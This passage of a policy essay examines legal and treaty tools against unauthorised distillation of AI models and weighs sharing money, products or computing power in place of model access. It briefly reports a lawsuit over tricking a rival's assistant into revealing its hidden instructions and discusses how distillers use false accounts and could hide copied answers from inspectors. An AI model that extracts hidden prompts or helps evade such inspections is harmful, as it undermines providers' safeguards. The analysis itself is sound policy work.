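A trade-secrets suit came close to raising this problem. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026, then dismissed xAI's rewritten claims without allowing another attempt. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used what the employees took. So, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains,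 the court never considered how xAI could have proved use.

A court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over training records. It has much less power over a developer abroad, and a judgment has little effect if the developer has no assets in the country and the courts in the developer's home country won't enforce it.

Contracts work best between two named companies that negotiated the terms. In November 2025 the legal publisher Fastcase sued the AI company Alexi, which had licensed Fastcase's case-law database for internal research. Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* reports that Fastcase accuses Alexi of using the data to become a direct competitor. A joint project would have similar agreements with licensed institutions, but not with anyone who buys their staff's conversations with the models.

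### Copyright, secrets and computer access

Copyright binds people even if they never agreed to a contract. But American copyright protects human authorship, and Henderson and Lemley conclude that AI companies probably own no copyright in what their models write. Several companies disclaim ownership of the outputs or assign it to the user, while still forbidding the user to compete with them.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal-research company, had no right to copy Thomson Reuters' content to build a competing AI service (Insurance Journal, 2025). Thomson Reuters could sue over text that its human editors had written. A provider would have a much weaker claim over text that its model wrote, even if a rival used it for the same purpose.

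The lack of copyright also weakens the contract. Federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a state-law claim that would in effect create a private right against copying. Courts in some parts of the United States therefore won't enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright leaves free, though other courts are more willing to.

A trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights fit this definition easily, but it is less clear whether answers that anyone can buy do. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works.

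The most useful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeal about an insurance quote website. The defendants' software collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, over three times the rate of Alibaba's busiest reported day. The court held that collecting public quotes on a scale no person could match might be an improper way to obtain a secret database. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

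The analogy is limited because Compulife's quotes together reproduced part of its database, whereas a student model doesn't reproduce its teacher's weights. A provider would need to persuade the court that the secret is everything the teacher has learned. The precedent is also least helpful against a developer that collects a small, well-chosen set of examples, such as the thousand used to train s1, because a person could gather those by hand.

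OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its rival Pathway in February 2025, accusing it of getting OpenEvidence's assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Pathway replied that instructions anyone could get by asking were not secret. The law firm Steptoe notes that OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its contract claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the whole suit in October, after Doximity bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the allegations in its existing case against Doximity. The court therefore never decided whether tricking a model counts as an improper way to learn a secret.

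The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that it may fit distillation campaigns more directly than trade-secret law, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. Henderson and Lemley expect it to be of little help to providers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break the Act's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by using information for a forbidden purpose. The Act therefore looks most useful against a distiller that returns under a false name after a ban, and least useful against a paying customer who gave accurate details and later trained on the answers. Someone who only bought transcripts would probably not be liable under it, because it punishes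 the entry and not the training.

A related law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It offers the project little protection if the model answers behind those locks have no copyright.

Competition law can work for or against the provider. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models in breach of OpenAI's rules. But Henderson and Lemley warn that courts could use antitrust law to strike down such rules, because the rules stop customers from becoming competitors. This risk would probably be greater for a joint project that was the only supplier of the most advanced models, though much would depend on whether its treaty exempted it from competition law.

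Antitrust law also makes companies cautious about telling each other whom they suspect. An analyst at the Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* that narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful, but that company lawyers will restrain such exchanges until regulators confirm this. American regulators gave such an assurance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress made it law the next year.

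These doctrines give a provider an arguable claim in most cases but a reliable one in few. Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, instead of letting companies do so through their terms of service.

### The American response and China's reply

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Under the memorandum, the government would share information with American companies, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It names no company, as Defense One (2026) notes, and imposes no penalty.

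On 15 April, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill that would go further, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the executive branch would have to identify the foreign developers and false-account networks behind distillation attacks. It would publish a list of attackers and update Congress each year for three years. A government committee would then vote on whether to put the listed attackers on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies it names. The president could also freeze their property.

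The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later step and shows passage by the full House as pending. Just Security's analyst expected that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. FDD Action (2026) supports the bill as a way to stop China from using distillation to get round chip controls. The Center for Data Innovation agrees that existing law is probably too weak, but wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

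The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) might do little for a joint project, because its stated purpose is to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models from foreign adversaries. A court or agency might not regard a model as American-owned if nine governments held shares in it, and a distiller in another member state would hardly count as a foreign adversary.

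The trade restrictions on the accused companies so far rest on grounds other than distillation. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still caught Zhipu distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In November the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba because of the risk that it would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

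Since 19 November, a wider rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. One source also said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If these accounts are right, losing access to chips or to other models' answers has hurt the developers more than anything a court has done.

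China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory and threatened countermeasures. It also accused Washington of a double standard. According to Chen and Li, the ministry said in July that many American AI companies distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. Just Security's analyst considers restrictions on critical minerals the most consequential form of retaliation, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. If a joint project punished a Chinese developer, all its members could face such measures, including those that voted against the punishment.

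### Duties that a treaty could add

A treaty could require every member to make unauthorised distillation an offence under its own law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the activities it bans. A distiller in a member state would then be bound whether or not it had accepted the project's terms, and so would a company that bought transcripts. The offence would not depend on copyright in the models' answers. Each member's police and courts could enforce the law against companies on its territory.

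The published plans contain parts of such a system, but none was written with distillation in mind.

| Possible duty | Nearest provision in a published plan | What the treaty would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid and punish unauthorised distillation | Petropoulos and colleagues allow expulsion for unauthorised technology transfer | An offence in each member's law |
| Open training records to inspection | Forethought's draft requires approval and oversight of the largest training runs; Belfield would inspect licensed bodies | Checks on training data, including in smaller runs |
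| Lose access after a breach | Forethought's draft withdraws API access from countries that lose their good standing | Distillation as a reason for withdrawal |
| Lose chip supplies after a breach | Hausenloy and colleagues would deny chips to states that break the rules; Forethought's draft would cut off AI-related trade | Distillation as a reason for the cut |

The last column is an inference about what the plans lack.

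The treaty would need to define the offence carefully. It might cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model without permission on text, marks or tasks that they know, or have reason to know, came from the project's models. American trade-secret law uses a similar test. This knowledge requirement would protect a start-up that built a product on an openly released model without knowing that the model's developer had distilled it illegally. The treaty could give the start-up time to switch to another model once it found out.

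Inspectors could search a developer's training files for the project's answers. To avoid reading everything, they could use software that divides both sets of text into short overlapping passages, converts each passage into a code and compares the codes. This would miss paraphrased answers, which produce different codes, and one-digit scores given by the project's models, which are too short to match. A dishonest developer might also show the inspectors files that omit the project's answers. The inspectors could check for this by rerunning a randomly chosen part of the training and comparing the result with weights the developer saved at the time, but they would need computing power and full access to the developer's software. Many companies would object to showing this much to inspectors from their competitors' home countries.

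A treaty could also put legal force behind the project's contracts. California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley discuss, requires developers to oblige licensees to keep hidden labels in AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A treaty could set a similar deadline for national operators of the project's models to suspend a customer after confirming a breach.

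The chance of having to pay a penalty would matter more than its size. If distillation saved a developer $100 million and the project could prove one case in five, only a penalty above $500 million would make distillation unprofitable on average. Few start-ups could pay that. Losing access to the project's models or to chips could deter them more, if the ban also covered related companies. Some Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks of being put on the Entity List.

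Like expulsion, these penalties could punish a whole country for one company's conduct. The project might also be unable to punish a member that supplied essential chipmaking equipment. The project could instead hold a government responsible only if that government ignored a warning or protected the distiller. Either would be easier to prove than state involvement in the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote only that the Chinese developers had "likely" acted with their government's awareness.

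Non-members would have no duty under the treaty, so the project's only sure remedy against them would be to stop selling them access.

### An international organisation in court

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts under their founding treaty or the law of the countries where they work. The project could still sue a distiller if its treaty gave it legal standing. But a party that sues generally has to accept related counterclaims, so the distiller could argue that the ban on distillation breaks competition law. The distiller would also ask to see the project's logs. An organisation's archives are normally protected from search, and the project's archives would contain other governments' conversations, so the project might have to drop a case to keep them private.

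Immunity might also leave a developer that the project wrongly cut off with no court in which to sue. The project might not be fully immune in the United States, since the Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that organisations covered by the International Organizations Immunities Act have only the immunity that foreign governments have. Foreign governments can be sued there over some commercial activities, and selling API access looks commercial. A treaty could grant wider immunity, but it would then need to create an appeals body to be fair to customers.

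The treaty would also have to specify who may sue. Leakage could harm the project, its investors and a company that had paid for a licence to distil, and all three might seek compensation for the same distillation campaign. Allowing only the project to sue would prevent duplicate claims. But the project might ignore a politically awkward case, so an injured company should at least be able to demand a decision on whether the project will sue.

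No existing court is an obvious choice. National courts would apply different rules and might favour a local company. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states, so the project could not bring one there. Most countries, including China, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention, with some exceptions. But arbitration requires consent, so it would work for account holders but not for people who bought transcripts. A special tribunal could cover everyone in the member states if the members agreed to obey it.

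### How much proof a member would accept

Members would probably argue most about the standard of proof. The United States can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens its interests. Courts normally require stronger proof, especially in criminal cases. A member might accept the lower standard for foreign rivals but demand the higher one for its own companies.

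An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose one suspected developer in ten really has distilled the project's models, and a test of the developer's model catches 80% of distillers but wrongly flags 5% of innocent developers. After a positive result, the chance that the developer is guilty is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

This might satisfy a civil court that requires only that guilt be more likely than innocence, but it's far too weak for a criminal conviction. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance of guilt to about 97%. If both tests relied on the project's own logs, the second would add less, because one mistake in the logs could affect both.

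The treaty could therefore require more proof for heavier penalties. One positive test, such as a match with a hidden mark in the answers, could justify an inspection. Suspending a developer's access might require evidence from its accounts as well. Cutting off a country's chip supply should perhaps require training records or testimony from insiders, reviewed by people who don't work for the project. Members would still have to decide what to infer if a developer refused an inspection. If refusal had no consequences, guilty developers would refuse, but treating it as proof of guilt would punish laboratories that refused only to protect military secrets.

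### Whether the ban would be an unfair restraint

The strongest objection to such a ban is that the public would have paid for the models. A company in a member state would help to fund the project through its taxes, might have to give up its own largest training runs, and would then be forbidden to learn from the results. Henderson and Lemley argue that private terms restricting such use discourage honest research, limit competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. A ban imposed by a body with a treaty-backed monopoly would have these effects more strongly than any company's terms.

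The project would probably have trained its own models on text that the public wrote. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes the two scholars' remark that there is "a certain hypocrisy" in defending training on the public's data while trying to stop others from doing the same.

Supporters of the ban can reply that paying for something through taxes doesn't give people an unlimited right to use it. Governments fund research reactors and still control who handles the fuel. If the members adopted the ban to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, an outside developer's loss would result from a public safety rule, as losses do for many other regulated businesses. Elected legislatures would also have approved the ban, so Henderson and Lemley's complaint about companies making law for themselves would not apply.

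This reply is convincing only if the ban is limited to what safety requires. A project that sold its models at a profit would have a commercial reason to forbid rivals, and members could easily describe a commercial rule as a safety rule. They could make this harder by exempting research and narrow models, and by lifting the ban on distilling a model once outsiders could freely download another with the same dangerous abilities. After that point, the ban would mostly protect the project's income. Companies in member states could still complain that they had been kept from distilling the model during the months when it was most valuable, and the project might owe them cheaper access or a licence in return.

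## Sharing money, products or computing power instead of access

A joint project could also share the benefits of its models without letting outsiders query them. In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Clare and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms: sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. The resources include computing power, data, skilled staff and information about training methods.

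They also describe three motives. Some supporters want faster growth and better public services in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves. Governments of leading AI countries may also have geopolitical aims, such as rewarding states that accept safety rules, making rivals less keen to race, or winning allies and customers.

Finished products are a further option, because someone who takes a drug that the project's model helped to discover never contacts the model.

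| Benefit | What the recipient gains | What an outside developer could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Freedom to buy whatever is most needed | Nothing about the model, but money for chips and staff |
| Drugs and other physical products | The product | The product's design |
| Software | A working program, perhaps with its source code | Code to train on |
| Computing power | The means to run or train models | Nothing about the model, but help in training a rival |
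| Data that the project's model wrote | Ready-made training material | The same as from saved answers |
| Information about training methods | Know-how for building models | A way to catch up without distillation |
| Access to the model | Help with almost any task | Whatever the answers teach a student model |

The table's last column is an inference from how distillation works.

### What the alternatives reveal

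Recipients can't learn anything about the project's model from money, but they can spend it on AI. The $33 million a year in the earlier example of the Intelsat draft's equal split would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is enough to train the example student from the discussion of compute thresholds more than twice. Few countries would spend the whole sum this way, but one with a national AI laboratory might.

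A rival chemist can analyse a drug and copy its molecule. But the drug reveals very little about how the model ruled out thousands of other molecules, which is the reasoning a student model would need. Publishing the research behind the drug would reveal more.

Software is more exposed, because its source code is the model's own output. Suppose the project gave away 10,000 programs of 50,000 lines each, at about ten tokens a line. That would be 5 × 10⁹ tokens, about a sixtieth of the amount assumed earlier for Alibaba's campaign, but all of it would be finished work that had presumably passed the project's tests. A distiller could have another model write a plausible request for each piece of code. Jiang's experiments suggest this could work fairly well, since removing the teacher's reasoning did nothing to protect its coding ability.

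The project could hide the source code by running the software on its own computers. But then a government could not inspect or repair a program that its hospitals relied on, and the project could switch the program off. Sharing source code for a limited number of important programs would be better than offering to write anything that anyone requested, which would amount to API access with slower replies.

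Sharing computing power also reveals nothing about the project's models, but it gives many distillers a resource they lack. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, according to the United Nations. If the fund spent all its money renting chips at $2 an hour, it could buy about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the Intelsat draft's threshold for a single training run. Split among 100 countries, that would be enough for each to train the example student twice.

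Clare and colleagues point out that a provider can adjust or withdraw computing power it supplies through the cloud, and could classify the work run on it to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. A stricter provider might let recipients run models but not train them. That rule would be hard to enforce against reinforcement learning, because much of the process consists of running a model through millions of attempts, which can look like ordinary use.

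The report's list of resources also includes training data and training methods, which would be risky for a joint project to share. Training data increasingly comes from strong models, so sharing the project's synthetic data would give outsiders its model's answers in bulk. Training methods would help outsiders build better models even if they never saw those answers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries. A project worried about leakage would have to control algorithms and data much more tightly than computing power.

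### What a reserved share would pay

Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity under Forethought's draft, half of it equally and half by population. If $\Pi$ is the annual profit, $n$ the number of qualifying countries, $P$ their total population and $p$ the population of one country, that country receives

$$0.05\,\Pi\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{p}{P}\right)$$

Suppose, as before, that the profit is $100 billion and 150 countries qualify, and that 6 billion people live in them.

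| Population of the country | Annual payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $33 million | About $3,300 |
| 5 million | $37.5 million | $7.50 |
| 100 million | $117 million | $1.17 |
| 1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.86 |

The equal half would transform the finances of a very small island state, but for most people in the world the payment would be about a dollar a year. The profit would have to reach $600 billion for the reserved shares to pay an average of $10 per person.

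A dollar also buys much less access than the project could provide for a dollar. At $15 per million tokens, 86 cents buys about 57,000 tokens, or fewer than 30 answers of 2,000 tokens each. If the model costs $2 per million tokens to run, as in the earlier example, the project could provide more than 200 such answers for the same 86 cents. So if people would mostly spend the money on answers, replacing access with cash would be an expensive way to prevent leakage.

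Access is worth much less to people who can't use it. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to figures that Clare and colleagues cite. Someone without internet access can still benefit from a vaccine or a cash payment. Cash is also more flexible than help in kind, since a government may need electricity or teachers more than it needs AI.

The recipients' 10% might shrink. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a computer model in which foreigners start with 60% of the equity in an economy. Their share falls as domestic savers, mainly the state, buy the new shares that companies issue. If a joint project with 100 shares sold another 100 to pay for data centres and reserved none for recipients, their 10% would become 5%. They wouldn't necessarily lose money immediately, since the project would own more, but they would get a smaller part of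 its later growth. The treaty could prevent this by reserving a tenth of every new issue for them.

### Promises that donors might not keep

The record of earlier promises is poor. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023. Clare and colleagues expect this record to make poorer countries sceptical of promises to share AI's benefits. Companies can also change their promises. According to the same report, OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and intended the excess to go to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

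*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives two examples from other fields. Developing countries have provided genetic material for research under international agreements, but usually haven't received their share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Governments also declared that space exploration should benefit all humanity, yet most poorer countries still gain little from space technology. In both cases, as in a joint project, the countries that owed the benefits controlled the technology, and the others had no easy way to make them share.

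A profit share written into a treaty would be more secure than voluntary aid, but there may be no profit to share for years if the project spends its income on larger models. Members would also decide which countries were in good standing, so a country could lose its payments in a dispute it considered unfair.

Money for the UN fund isn't assured either. After Guterres's February speech, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he would "soon" present recommendations for it. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a separate network to share AI skills.

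### Dependence on the project

Even reliable payments would not satisfy critics who object to depending on foreign AI. At a UN Security Council session in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at that year's UN meetings, up from five in 2022. A country that received only money or finished products would be even less involved in the technology than a user.

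A country that receives products instead of access might also get the wrong ones. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that poorer countries often have to adopt systems that developers designed for very different places. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a policymaker described AI without the Khmer language as useless to Cambodians. A Cambodian developer with access to a model could at least try to fix this. If the project supplied only finished software, Cambodia would have to persuade the project's staff that supporting Khmer was worth their time.

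The project could give poorer countries more influence by letting them choose the products. For example, a group of health ministries could specify a test for a neglected disease and promise to buy any that met the specification, and the project could use its model to develop one. Donors have used such advance purchase commitments for vaccines. These commitments suit large, well-defined needs much better than the thousands of small problems that a local company might solve with a model.

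For countries that receive money instead of access, the most lasting disadvantage may be lack of practice with AI. Organisations that use AI learn which jobs it does badly, how to check its work and how to reorganise around it. If a joint project paid outside countries for five years instead of giving them access to its models, their companies would start learning five years later than those in member states. Clare and colleagues also warn that automation could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. Cash would replace some of a government's lost income, but it would not make the country's companies competitive again.

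How serious this is depends on what people are owed. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI, accept that redistributed money can meet this claim. But they think technology often has advantages over aid, which tends to come with conditions and distortions. They treat having a say in how the technology is governed as a separate matter. On this view, a large enough payment could give people what they are owed materially without resolving Wagner's complaint.

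Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, would judge an arrangement by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds local capacity. Cash can do well on the first two criteria, but it gives a country no voice in setting standards. It builds local capacity only if the government spends it on training people and gives those people a reason to stay. Only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022.

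Access doesn't remove dependence, though. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that combines grants with credits for using Anthropic's models in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) suggests that such philanthropy may create further dependence, because a clinic that builds its work around one company's model would struggle if the credits stopped. The paper recommends independent evaluation of the systems and open testing tools that work with any provider's model. A joint project could adopt both without revealing its model's reasoning.

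Other critics ask for stronger rights or alternatives to the rich countries' help. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7 to give enforceable guarantees of lasting access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, accept that some dependence is inevitable but think developing countries could get more from their resources by pooling them. *Position* (2026) proposes taxes on AI use that countries without advanced chips could collect themselves. That would make them less reliant on donors, but a country can tax AI use only if its people have access to AI.

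### Which motive each form can serve

Money and finished products can be adequate substitutes for access when the goal is economic growth, if the payments are large and reliable. Products such as vaccines are particularly suitable for needs that many countries share, but products are poor substitutes for the everyday help a model can give a teacher or a small company. An older model that outsiders had already matched could provide much of that help with little further leakage, while money and products spread some of the gains from the newest model.

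Money and products can do little for a country's self-determination, but computing power can do much more if the country also has trained people, data and electricity. It may even help more than access, since a country with its own model doesn't need the project's permission to use it. But a country that succeeded would become another capable developer outside the project, possibly without any distillation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, want to combine technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A project could come closest to this by providing enough computing power for local-language and medical models and checking that recipients did not train general ones. Some recipients would reasonably object that such checks undermine the self-determination that the computing power was meant to support.

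For geopolitical aims, money can work better than access. In the earlier model of a state's incentives, a state obeyed if the benefits minus the cost of obeying, $B - C$, exceeded the part it could get through leakage anyway, $sB$. If the project keeps its promises with probability $q$, the condition becomes

$$qB - C > sB$$

With $B = 10$ and $C = 4$, access that leaks 30% of its value is a sufficient reward only if $q$ is above 0.7. If the state values a profit share as much as access, the share is sufficient whenever $q$ is above 0.4, because it can't leak. The project could raise $q$ by paying a large sum in advance, but a state that already had the money would have less reason to keep obeying. Payments are useful as a reward because the project can stop them, but this also makes it dangerous for a poor country to build its budget around them.

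Products such as repairs to widely used software can improve shared security. Computing power is the least suitable reward for a rival state. Clare and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between states and tempts the lagging one into a race it would otherwise have avoided. A large gift of chips could well have the same effect.
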